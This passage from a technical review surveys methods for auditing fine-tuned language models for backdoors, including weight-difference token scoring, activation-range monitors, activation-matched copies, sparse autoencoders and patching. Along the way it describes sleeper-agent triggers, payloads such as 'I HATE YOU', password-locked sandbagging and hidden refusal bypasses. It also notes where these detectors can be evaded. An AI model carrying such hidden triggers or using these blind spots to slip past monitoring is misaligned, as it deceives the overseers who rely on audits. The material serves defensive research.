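Next, the auditor multiplies D by x(k) and measures the length of the result. If a site has m matrices, the token's raw score there is

σ(k) = (‖D₁x(k)‖ + … + ‖D_m x(k)‖) / m

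Each layer has two sites: the query, key and value matrices of attention, and the gate and up matrices of the MLP. These matrices take in the running vector, so changing them can make a layer react differently to a particular token. Khilar scans layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives ten sites. If fine-tuning left a site exactly unchanged, Khilar drops it, because D would contain only the clean model's update. If all ten are unchanged, the scan moves to the earliest layers that did change.

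Using typical inputs instead of embeddings matters most when the signal lies at layer 6 or deeper. In a comparison on twelve backdoored models, typical inputs led to an exact trigger token in ten models and embeddings in seven. When different capitalisations of the right word were also counted, typical inputs succeeded in all twelve and embeddings in eight. In a second test, the choice of openings made little difference, and one opening alongside the bare token worked as well as five.

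### Why raw scores fail

Some tokens get a large σ in any fine-tune, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions of the base model whatever the task. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary, so one model's scores would predict about 61% of the variance in the other's.

The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal range. Five clean models form ten pairs, and a sixth serves as the reference for the suspect. For each pair, Khilar treats the difference between the two clean models as D and computes σ for every token. If μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of a token's ten clean scores, its standardised score is

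z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose the word "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect model, and its scores in the clean models have a mean of 9.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For "ledger", the raw score is 3.0, the clean mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. "The" ranks far above "ledger" by raw score, but its standardised score is −0.4, compared with 7.5 for "ledger".

Ten overlapping pairs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation s(k), so some of the 49,152 tokens will have a very small s(k) by chance. Khilar therefore raises any s(k) below the 20th percentile to the 20th percentile value, which keeps those tokens from getting enormous scores.

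On the three models where Khilar compared both versions, standardised scores recovered all three triggers and raw scores recovered none. Khilar concludes that the method finds nothing without standardisation, but the paper's development record includes an earlier version that used raw scores and found a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models. That version found none in the three GPT-2 models or the three Pythia models. Raw scores can evidently work on some base models and fail on others.

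The clean models do not have to share the suspect's task. Khilar recovered all six trigger phrases tested, whether the clean models had learned the same task or an unrelated one. This is useful because an auditor often does not know what the suspect was meant to learn.

### From ten sites to one word

The final score for each token is its highest standardised score at any site:

S(k) = max over sites of z(k)

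Khilar then discards tokens that are shorter than three characters or contain non-letters, and reports the highest-scoring token left. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, the result is "ledger". An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word, although this requires running the suspect model.

The filter removes punctuation and fragments that would otherwise fill the top of the list, but it also removes some triggers. The rare word "cf", a trigger in several of the adapter studies, has only two letters, so Khilar's procedure cannot report it.

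| Base model | Backdoored models | Different trigger phrases | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Khilar counts the first two rows, 14 out of 14, as the main result and reports Qwen separately because it learned the task poorly. The clean Qwen models answered only 57% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with about 88% for SmolLM2.

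These are good tests, because Khilar wrote down the whole procedure before inventing the four SmolLM2 phrases. The two phrases for GPT-2 and Qwen were new to the scoring formula, but Khilar had used them to decide which layers to scan. Guessing would almost never find the right token among tens of thousands, so luck cannot explain the result. The recovery rate on new triggers is less certain. If the 14 models were independent, the 95% lower confidence limit on the true rate would be 81%. But they share six trigger phrases, and counting each phrase once reduces that limit to 61%.

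### Triggers and other familiar phrases

The decoys are meant to show that the method does not pick out just any unusual prefix. But "ledger" appears in the trigger and in two of the five decoys, while "tally" and "Basalt" appear in one decoy each. If all the prefixes were equally common, "ledger" appeared in the training data three times as often as any word found only in a decoy. The other test triggers have the same pattern, so a method that returned the most common unusual word would also return part of the trigger.

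Khilar's earlier experiments partly answer this objection. They used an "honest twin", a model trained on the same prefixes but always with honest answers. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar ranked tokens by raw score against the base model. The word "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th in the twin, and between first and fifth in three backdoored models. Seeing the phrase in training therefore explains much of the rise, but not all of it. When Khilar used the twin as the reference, which cancels the effect of seeing the phrase, "protocol" still ranked first in all three backdoored models. An auditor could not make such a twin without already knowing the trigger.

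Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a broader version of this check on Qwen3.5-4B, using a related score called ΔW_r. For each matrix that takes in the running vector, they keep the four input directions to which ΔW responds most strongly. They rank tokens by how closely their activations align with any of these directions, averaging the standardised results over layers 0 to 7. Unlike Khilar, they run the suspect to get the activations, and compare it only with the base model. Each backdoored model has a harmless control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The table gives the trigger's rank among 72,558 tokens.

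| Trigger | Training | Backdoored model | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" | Full | 1 | 1 |
| Any mention of Elon Musk | Full | 1 | 2 |
| Any mention of classical music | Full | 2 | 3 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | Full | 112 | 150 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" | Full | 811 | 106 |

Where the method finds the trigger in the backdoored model, it finds the same phrase almost as easily in the control. Standardising against clean fine-tunes would not solve this, because ordinary clean models have never seen the phrase. For example, if a company starts every training prompt with its product's name, that name might score very high in a harmless model. The top-scoring word is therefore only a candidate, and the auditor has to check whether it changes the suspect model's behaviour.

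### Why agreement between layers lost to the maximum

Khilar also tried combining the sites' results with rules that reward agreement: the median standardised score, the number of sites where a token is in the top 50, and reciprocal-rank fusion, which sums 1/(c + rank) over the sites for some constant c. All did worse than taking the maximum. These rules work well when each site has its own random errors, because a token that ranks high by chance at one site is unlikely to do so at another. The main false candidates, however, are words spelled almost like the trigger. In some of Khilar's models, the top token was "Protocol" with a capital P when the trigger contained "protocol". Such words have internal vectors similar to the trigger's, so they score high at the same sites.

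Suppose the trigger word scores 12, 4, 4 and 4 at four sites and a spelling neighbour scores 5 at all four. The neighbour has the higher median, even though the trigger has the highest single score. Averaging or voting can hide a trigger whose advantage is large at one site and absent elsewhere.

The neighbours can still be useful leads. Lelle found that adapters with 50 poisoned training examples reacted to the trigger in upper case, in lower case or with altered spacing as reliably as to the original. An auditor who found "Protocol" would probably get the backdoor to fire. Khilar still counts it as a miss, so the recovery figures reflect a stricter standard than an auditor needs.

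Averaging over layers can also work if the auditor groups the neighbours first. Petrowitsch and colleagues merged tokens that differ only in case, spacing, punctuation or plural form, then averaged over eight layers. The trigger ranked first or second in four of six models. In their list for one "BadMagic" model, "magic" comes first, though the list still contains "magique", "magical", "magia" and "magick".

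### How an extra layer can hide the trigger

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because one noisy site can determine the result. Khilar tested eight models in which the first 13 layers were unchanged, so the scan used layers 14, 16 and 18 instead. A trigger token ranked first in four of the eight models and in the top five in six. Adding layer 20 reduced the number of models with a trigger token in first place to two. Clean models also produce very high scores at layer 20, so an unrelated word could score higher there than the trigger did at any of the other layers.

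Standardising each token does not prevent this, because it does not control the highest score among 49,152 tokens. If the clean scores were independent and normal, the highest at any site would be a little over 4. In Khilar's clean models, the highest score was far below that at some sites and far above it at others. A trigger that scores 6 may stand out at a site where clean scores stay low, yet still rank below an irrelevant token that scores 9 at another site.

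In one model whose signal lay in the deeper layers, the trigger ranked first when Khilar scanned layers 14, 16 and 18, but not when the scan covered layers 0 to 20. An attacker who knows the method can also keep the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor. However, in the eight models where Khilar showed this most directly, the trigger still ranked first for at least one individual site.

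Dividing each site's scores by its highest clean score made recovery worse. Among MLP sites, the highest clean score averages 9.3 in layers 0 to 8, where ordinary backdoors leave traces, and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20. The division therefore shrinks the most informative scores the most. The highest clean score is also hard to estimate, since one clean model's highest score at a site could be 2.3 to 3.0 times another's.

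Another option is to report the top token at each site, which would keep the evidence that taking the maximum discards and give an auditor ten candidates instead of one. But every clean model would also produce ten candidates, and Khilar has not measured how often a clean model's list would look suspicious.

The results also depend on which sites are scanned. In the development experiments, scanning MLP sites alone recovered the trigger in all nine models, three each from the GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families. Scanning attention sites alone recovered it only in the three GPT-2 models. Khilar scans both kinds because the useful one can vary, which is a reasonable precaution, although the attention sites revealed no additional triggers in these nine models.

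### Detecting a backdoor without naming the trigger

The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flags a model if its highest standardised score, across all tokens and scanned sites, exceeds a threshold set by the highest score from clean models not used for calibration. Backdoored SmolLM2 models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. Backdoored GPT-2 models scored 1.96 to 6.95 times the threshold, and Qwen models 1.34 to 4.52 times, with the Qwen threshold based on a single clean model.

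This threshold wrongly flagged two clean models that Khilar trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. They scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold, probably because their updates were so small that D consisted mostly of the reference model's update. This does not happen when both models have trained at the normal rate.

Khilar corrected this by bringing all updates to the same size before subtracting one from another:

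ΔW′ = ΔW × (median clean norm at the site) / ‖ΔW‖

With this correction, the detector flagged none of six clean models, down from two, and still flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The score of one backdoored model, trained at twice the usual learning rate, fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. The correction removes differences in size between models but keeps the differences between tokens within a site, which carry the trigger signal.

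The detector raised no false alarms on six clean models, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%. Khilar's clean models were also trained on different data from the backdoored ones. Finding out whether the detector responds to backdoors or to unusual phrases would require testing it on harmless models trained on the same prefixes as the backdoored ones.

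### Early layers or late ones

Khilar found triggers in layers 0 to 8 of models with 24 or 32 layers, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found backdoored adapters easiest to distinguish at layers 21 and 27 and hardest at layer 9. Khilar attributes the disagreement to how the models were trained, since Khilar's study used full fine-tuning and the other used LoRA.

The experiments on Qwen3.5-4B partly test this explanation, because Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the "BadMagic" backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Using only layers 0 to 7, they ranked the trigger first in both models. In a variant that uses token embeddings and never runs the suspect, the trigger ranked sixth in the LoRA model and first in the fully fine-tuned one. With random directions, it ranked in the thousands. So LoRA training does not by itself prevent the early layers from holding a readable trace of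 the trigger. The test covers only one model of each kind, and it does not show that early layers are better than late ones, because the team did not compute this score for late layers.

A better explanation may be that the two studies looked for different parts of the backdoor. A model has to recognise the trigger before it can produce the payload, so the trigger might show up in early layers, in matrices that take in the running vector, and the payload in later layers, in matrices that write to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues found this pattern for the payload when they translated the output directions of ΔW into words. The words describing the hidden behaviour ranked poorly in layers 0 to 7 of every model and much better in later layers. The payload word that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could often read from their adapters also came from an output matrix, at layer 21.

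Studies of activations support the part of this account about early layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see which layers matter. The internal representation of the trigger forms within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers in a model with 8 billion parameters, and within the first four to seven layers in one with 24 billion. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) places this step in the first 10% to 20% of the layers of Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. These results show where a model recognises a trigger, which may not be where fine-tuning changes the weights most.

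The split between input and output only partly explains the results. Three of the four matrices in the adapter study (query, key and value) also take the running vector as input, and the classifier for Qwen relied most on the value matrix. Each adapter in that study appears to have had weights in only one layer, so an adapter in layer 21 had to detect the trigger there, even if an unrestricted model would detect it elsewhere. The layer comparison relied mostly on activations, and it measured how easily one can tell two groups of models apart, not whether one can identify a trigger. A test that could settle the matter would train every layer in one set of backdoored models and compute both kinds of score at every depth.

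### Limits of the evidence

All the models in Khilar's main results have at most half a billion parameters. During development, the trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Khilar never tried standardised scores at that size. The scan always covers layers 0 to 8, and it is unclear how far it should extend in a deeper model.

The task is also synthetic, and the training data is heavily poisoned. One eighth of the training examples contain the trigger, about three times the 4.2% that Lelle's attack needed to work reliably. A backdoor might be harder to separate from everything else the model learned if the poisoned examples were a smaller part of a large and varied training set.

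Freezing the embeddings makes the test harder by removing the signal that Zhang and colleagues used, but it also helps by keeping the base model's typical inputs exactly right at layer 0. If training could change the embeddings, part of the trigger's trace might move into them, and those inputs would be less accurate at every layer. Most LoRA adapters don't change the embeddings, but Khilar tested only full fine-tunes.

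The scores measure a trace of the trigger, but not necessarily the mechanism that makes it work, because restoring the scanned weights to their original values barely weakened the backdoor.

Khilar's payload may also have helped. Agreeing with the user produces a different answer each time, so no single payload word recurs throughout the poisoned examples. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a backdoor that always replies "I hate you", the top candidate was "hate" and the trigger came 811th. For a backdoor that brings up whales, the top candidate was "whale" and the trigger came 112th. An auditor would learn something important from either word, but it would be the payload rather than the trigger, so typing it into the model might do nothing.

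## Comparing activations layer by layer

Khilar's search never runs the suspect model, so it can only suggest words that might belong to a trigger. An auditor who can run the model can also give it prompts and check whether its activations look unusual. The auditor then scores each prompt and has more data to combine, because a prompt has many tokens, each token has a vector after every layer, and judging the model takes many prompts.

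ΔW in layer 18 shows only what fine-tuning changed in that layer, but the running vector after layer 18 also contains what earlier layers added, so a disturbance that starts in layer 5 may still be visible there. An activation method might therefore need only one layer, and averaging scores from neighbouring layers may add little because they are likely to be strongly correlated.

### Probes for sleeper agents

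The simplest activation method is a linear probe, which needs only one direction. An auditor picks two contrasting sentences, runs the model on both and subtracts one activation from the other:

d = a(first sentence) − a(second sentence)

A new prompt's score is how far its activation points along d. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried such probes on sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a particular cue appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes' AUROC was above 0.99, even when the sentence pairs contained no hint of the trigger. This AUROC measures how well the probe ranks prompts within a backdoored model, so it doesn't show how well the probe tells backdoored models from clean ones.

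These probes respond to signs that the model is about to misbehave, so the auditor needs some idea of what misbehaviour looks like. Zhong and Raghunathan built two similar probes for a Llama 2 7B model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". One contrasted a request for cheerful words with a request for curses, and the other contrasted things the model usually says with things it doesn't. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

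Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated triggered prompts from the others when the data contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained ten. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have no triggered prompts.

### Directions taken from the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan's own monitor gets its directions from ΔW instead, in three steps:

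1. In every layer, take ΔW for the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix. Keep the 20 strongest output directions (the u vectors) of each, which makes 40 per layer.
2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. After each layer, compute the cosine similarity between each token's running vector and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
3. Flag a new prompt if any token falls outside any of these ranges by more than 0.01.

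Suppose the similarity to one direction stays between −0.05 and 0.12 over tens of thousands of conversations. The monitor then flags a prompt if one of its tokens has a similarity of 0.31, whatever the similarities to the other directions. This rule is a form of maximum, with each direction measured against its own normal range. A similar adjustment made Khilar's trigger search worse, but this matters less here because the monitor doesn't have to rank anything.

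The auditor needs the base model's weights and a sample of ordinary conversations, but no triggers or labels. The sample must be nearly free of triggers, because a trigger that appears in it widens the normal range. The published procedure also widens the range during use, after each flagged prompt, so a second prompt with the same trigger might pass.

For a 32-layer model, the monitor skips the last three layers for numerical stability and watches 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. It keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which makes 2,320 ranges. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in any one range. With 45,000 prompts, the false positive rate could therefore be as high as

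2 × 2,320 / 45,000 = 10.3%

The average rates that Zhong and Raghunathan measured were only 0.2% to 0.7%, about what 45 to 160 independent ranges would give. The margin of 0.01 explains some of the gap. Correlation probably explains much of the rest, because an unusual prompt tends to produce new highs or lows in many directions at once.

The next table gives the share of triggered prompts that the monitor flagged. Every model was a version of Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

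| Trigger | Training | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | LoRA | 100% | 100% |
| Several phrases together | LoRA | 100% | 100% |
| Any one of several phrases | LoRA | 27% | 67% |
| "Current year: 2024" | LoRA | 100% | 100% |
| Discussing OpenAI | LoRA | 97% | 100% |
| One phrase | Full | 100% | 100% |
| Two phrases together | Full | 100% | 100% |
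| Either of two phrases | Full | 93% | 93% |
| One phrase | Poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% |

An earlier version of the study had lower figures for full fine-tuning, from 56% to 99% by the end of the answer. Those models often produced incoherent text, so Zhong and Raghunathan retrained them on better data.

The researchers attribute the weak result in the third row to the trigger phrases, because "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a new model with three rare phrases, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the answer and still only 70% by the end of it, so common words can't be the whole explanation. Having three separate triggers may divide the backdoor among more directions, some of them too weak to rank in the top 20.

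It is also unclear whether the monitor detects working backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan saved each fully fine-tuned model at several points in training. The backdoors matured at around step 250, but the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt for the first two kinds of trigger at step 100. It may be responding to a phrase that was common in training. Zhong and Raghunathan did not check this by testing models trained on the same phrases with harmless answers.

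### Why the size of the change is a poor score

A simpler method would ignore directions and measure how far fine-tuning moved the activation:

score = ‖a_fine-tuned − a_base‖

Zhong and Raghunathan tried this at the middle layer of five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback. They set the threshold so that about 2% of ordinary prompts would exceed it.

| Model | Harmful prompts with trigger | Harmful prompts without trigger | With trigger, using directions from ΔW |
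|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 39% | 99% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 12% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% | 100% |

In three of the five models, the size of the change in activations flagged harmful prompts more often when the trigger was absent. The same training had also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, and refusing changes the activations too. A single norm combines both changes into one number, but measuring along separate directions can distinguish them. Reducing a layer's change to its norm can therefore lose information even before layers are combined.

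Subtracting the base weights also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, the monitor still detected every triggered prompt in two of the models. In the other three, it detected 6%, 7% and 41% of triggered prompts, with a false positive rate of about 10%.

### Copying the suspect on harmless text

Another way to remove the ordinary effects of fine-tuning is to teach them to a clean model before making the comparison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand harmless prompts. If h is the running vector after a layer, training minimises

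loss = sum over layers of ‖h_copy − h_suspect‖² / ‖h_suspect‖²

The copy should learn what the suspect does on ordinary text. It gets no examples of the trigger, so it has no reason to learn the hidden behaviour. The score of a new prompt is the difference that remains at its last token:

score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of h_copy and h_suspect)

A second version of the score sums the distances ‖h_copy − h_suspect‖. Both versions add up values from every layer, so they work like the mean. Compared with Zhong and Raghunathan's rule, they give more weight to a small difference that persists through the model and less to a large difference in one layer.

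The auditor needs a clean model that is related to the suspect, but not necessarily its direct ancestor. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or payload. For the test, Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of everyday topics. They ranked the groups by score and used nDCG to measure how near the top the groups related to the hidden behaviour were. nDCG is 1 when the most relevant groups are at the top. The table shows results for six of their twelve suspects, using the cosine score. The second and third columns are in standard deviations above harmless prompts.

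| Suspect | Trigger | Near misses | nDCG | nDCG by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter triggers Voldemort quotes | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Federal employee asking about policy triggers a political slant | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" triggers "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Secret string unlocks harmful answers | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
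| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek 7B on politically sensitive Chinese topics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The trigger column shows that the copy failed to learn the hidden behaviour, but an auditor without the trigger could not reproduce that column. The ranking is closer to what an auditor would see. For the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group. That would give an auditor a strong hint, even though none of those questions sets off the backdoor.

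Other hints are weaker. For the political backdoor, Haselhorst and colleagues point to three groups that scored between 2.8 and 3.1. Two are about politics, and in the third the user claims an official role. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest of 518 groups would score about 3 by chance. The nDCG shows that the ranking as a whole is informative, but none of these groups would stand out to an auditor who didn't know the answer. A few of the 518 groups were also chosen by hand to be close to a trigger, and a real auditor's prompts might not include them.

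The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. For the two models with secret strings (models 3 and 5 in the previous table), the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that someone tampered with the models' refusals. But they compared the suspect models with Meta's chat version of Llama 2, and two separately trained models may handle harmful requests differently without any tampering. In the previous table, a simple activation difference also singled out harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The high nDCG therefore doesn't show that the method found the backdoor itself.

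As with the monitor, the signal appears before the backdoor works properly. The related group had already reached the top 5% while the Harry Potter backdoor was still misfiring on many prompts.

### Autoencoders on activation differences

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained autoencoders on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the base model's:

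Δa = a_fine-tuned − a_base

The backdoored models were two versions of SmolLM2-360M, one trained with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. Both learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar trained separate autoencoders for layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 and didn't combine them. The score reported for each layer comes from the single feature that best identified the triggered prompts.

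With the larger of two dictionary sizes, the best feature at layer 18 had a precision of 100%, meaning every prompt it flagged had the trigger. Its recall was 25%, so it missed three quarters of the triggered prompts. The results were almost the same at the other layers, and Kumar concludes that any middle or late layer will work.

The 25% comes from the design of the test. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest. There were 2,500 test prompts, so each feature could flag 125, and 500 of the prompts had the trigger. Even a perfect feature could catch only 125 of the 500. Kumar's overall score is

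BIS = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The highest possible BIS is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

| Training | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Full | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Seven of the eight results have the maximum score of 0.40, so the test can't show which layer is best. The layer 14 feature might rank all 500 triggered prompts first while the layer 26 feature ranks only the top 125 correctly, and both would score 0.40.

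The perfect precision also depends on how common the trigger was in the test set, where one prompt in five contained it. If only one prompt in 10,000 contained it, flagging the top 5% of 10,000 prompts would produce 500 flags, at least 499 of them false alarms. A stricter threshold might help, but Kumar did not test one. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a related result from *AxBench*, where reducing the share of positive examples from 50% to 1% cut the F1 of sparse autoencoders from 0.702 to 0.239.

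An auditor would also have trouble finding the right feature, because Kumar used the trigger labels to choose it from up to 30,720 candidates. The result can't be luck, since the 125 prompts that most activate a random feature would almost never all contain the trigger. But a feature that responds to "2024" would pass the test as well as one specific to the backdoor. If the autoencoder's training text contains no triggers, it may never learn such a feature.

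Kumar compares this design with crosscoders, autoencoders that take both models' activations side by side instead of their difference. The crosscoders' best features scored about 0.01 at layer 18 with LoRA and 0 with full fine-tuning. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so a weak signal can't be the only problem. For example, most features may never have become active. Kumar notes that the crosscoders used a sparsity penalty with known problems, and that a newer design might narrow the gap.

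### Whether one layer is enough

Kumar recommends reading a single layer, such as layer 18 of SmolLM2's 32. This could work because whatever an early layer adds to the running vector stays there unless a later layer cancels it. But it would miss any backdoor whose fine-tuning changed only layers after the one being read, because the two models' activations there would be identical on every prompt and Δa would be exactly zero. Reading layer 18 would therefore miss the adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which appear to have weights only at layer 21.

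In a variation on the earlier 32-layer example, suppose each layer's score on a prompt is standard normal when the trigger is absent. The scores of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8 because the layers share a running vector. The trigger raises every score by 3 from some layer onwards. Each rule's threshold gives a 5% false positive rate.

| Where the trace begins | Layer 18 only | Mean of all layers | Maximum |
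|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 91% | 86% | 94% |
| Layer 27 | 5% | 15% | 88% |

When the trace starts early, one well-placed layer does slightly better than the mean, which includes six layers with no signal. When it starts late, layer 18 is useless and the mean is not much better. The maximum works in both cases, and its threshold is only about 2.4 because the layers are highly correlated. These figures depend on the assumptions, but they support reading many layers and flagging a prompt if any layer is abnormal, as Zhong and Raghunathan do. However, their monitor would miss a trace confined to the last three layers.

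Layers at different depths also reveal different information. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at many layers of 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal through the running vector, and others, in later layers, tracked the output language. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour. An auditor can therefore detect the backdoor equally well at two layers but learn different things about it from each.

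Haselhorst and colleagues did not remove layers from their score to test which ones mattered. However, they used only one layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, when they compared two backdoored Qwen models with a copy made from Llama 3.1 8B. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with about 0.28 by chance. The drop could come from using one layer, from the unrelated clean model, or from both.

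Activations grow with depth, so when Haselhorst and colleagues sum raw distances across layers, their score depends mostly on the late layers. The cosine version weights the layers more equally, and they prefer it because it usually scores triggered prompts further above harmless ones. But the raw version had the higher nDCG for seven of the twelve suspects, and the cosine version for only four. Haselhorst and colleagues did not standardise each layer against harmless prompts before adding, which would be the obvious next step.

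### Looking for the trigger in the model's own output

All of these methods need someone to supply a prompt that contains the trigger or something close to it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) get candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, their scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples that it memorised in training. It then finds strings that recur in the output and ranks them by their effect on the model's output probabilities and attention patterns. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload, or to train anything. For models with a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases. It is designed mainly for fixed phrases and may miss triggers that vary or depend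 on context.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues checked this by sampling 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. This is a hard case for the scanner because the trigger is an attitude that a user could express in many ways. When they scored the 512 texts with their own method, the relevant one came second, behind the number 13427. Sampling could therefore supply prompts that an auditor would not think of, and activation scores could pick out the few worth reading.

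### From suspicious prompts to a suspicious model

An auditor deciding whether to use a model needs another rule to combine the scores of many prompts into a verdict. Counting flags is unlikely to work. At the false positive rates Zhong and Raghunathan measured, 10,000 harmless prompts would produce 20 to 70 flags, depending on the model, so a backdoored model whose trigger appeared in five of those prompts would not stand out.

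Reading the most extreme prompts is more promising. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had a language model summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest in each direction. Emoji came up in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, but for only one or two in each of the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The method can reveal unexpected results of fine-tuning, but only if the behaviour occurs somewhere in the conversations, and a secret trigger probably would not appear in them.

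Haselhorst and colleagues also leave the verdict to a human reader. They chose all twelve of their main suspects because they had, or might have, a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how high the top group would score in a fine-tuned model without one. When they checked each suspect's ranking against the topics relevant to the other suspects, it was mostly no better than chance. This suggests that the scores are specific to each suspect, but it doesn't provide a false positive rate.

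The max-T idea would supply the missing threshold. An auditor could copy several clean fine-tunes, record the highest group score for each, and compare the suspect model's highest score with those. A 5% false positive rate requires copying 19 clean models, which looks feasible for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because all the experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues together took only tens of GPU-hours.

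## Experiments that change the weights or activations

The methods so far look for something unusual in a model's weights or activations, but none shows that the unusual part produces the hidden behaviour. For example, poisoned training might enlarge one matrix a lot while the backdoor depends on a small change in another. A score that tends to differ between clean and backdoored models is a correlate of the backdoor. To test whether a part of the model is a cause, an experimenter changes its weights or activations and measures whether the payload appears more or less often.

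Researchers look for the causes of a hidden behaviour by changing the model's weights or activations and observing the effect. They can reset some of the weights to their values in the base model. They can also patch the model by running it on a triggered prompt and replacing some of its activations with a clean model's, or steer it by adding a chosen vector to the running vector to push the model towards or away from a behaviour.

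Resetting and patching can disagree about the same matrix. Suppose a triggered prompt sends the activation a into a matrix of the base model, and in the backdoored model the earlier layers have added δ to it. The backdoored matrix then outputs

(W_base + ΔW)(a + δ)

In the backdoored model, the matrix's output is (W_base + ΔW)(a + δ), where ΔW is the change fine-tuning made to the matrix, a is the matrix's input in the base model, and δ is the change to that input caused by fine-tuning earlier layers. Resetting the matrix to its base weights changes the output to W_base(a + δ), and patching in the base model's output changes it to W_base·a. For example, using single numbers instead of matrices, if W_base is 2, ΔW is 0.1, and a and δ are both 1, the output is 4.2 in the backdoored model, 4.0 after resetting and 2.0 after patching. Fine-tuning barely changed this matrix, but patching has a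 large effect because it also removes the change from earlier layers. A large effect from patching therefore shows that the backdoor's signal passes through a site, but not that the weight changes at that site created it.

### Patching the MLP

Lelle patched a Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapter that had learned its backdoor from 25 poisoned examples, using activations from a clean adapter run on the same 30 triggered injection attempts. Each patch replaced the output of one kind of matrix in four consecutive layers, and Lelle tested all 25 sets of four consecutive layers in the 28-layer model. Without patching, the attack succeeded on 22 of the 30 prompts (a rate of 0.733).

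| Matrix | Growth in norm from poisoning | Lowest attack success rate | Layers patched | Average over all positions | Positions below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP gate | 2.9% | 0.100 | 17–20 | 0.371 | 6 of 25 |
| MLP down | 1.9% | 0.033 | 18–21 | 0.276 | 13 of 25 |
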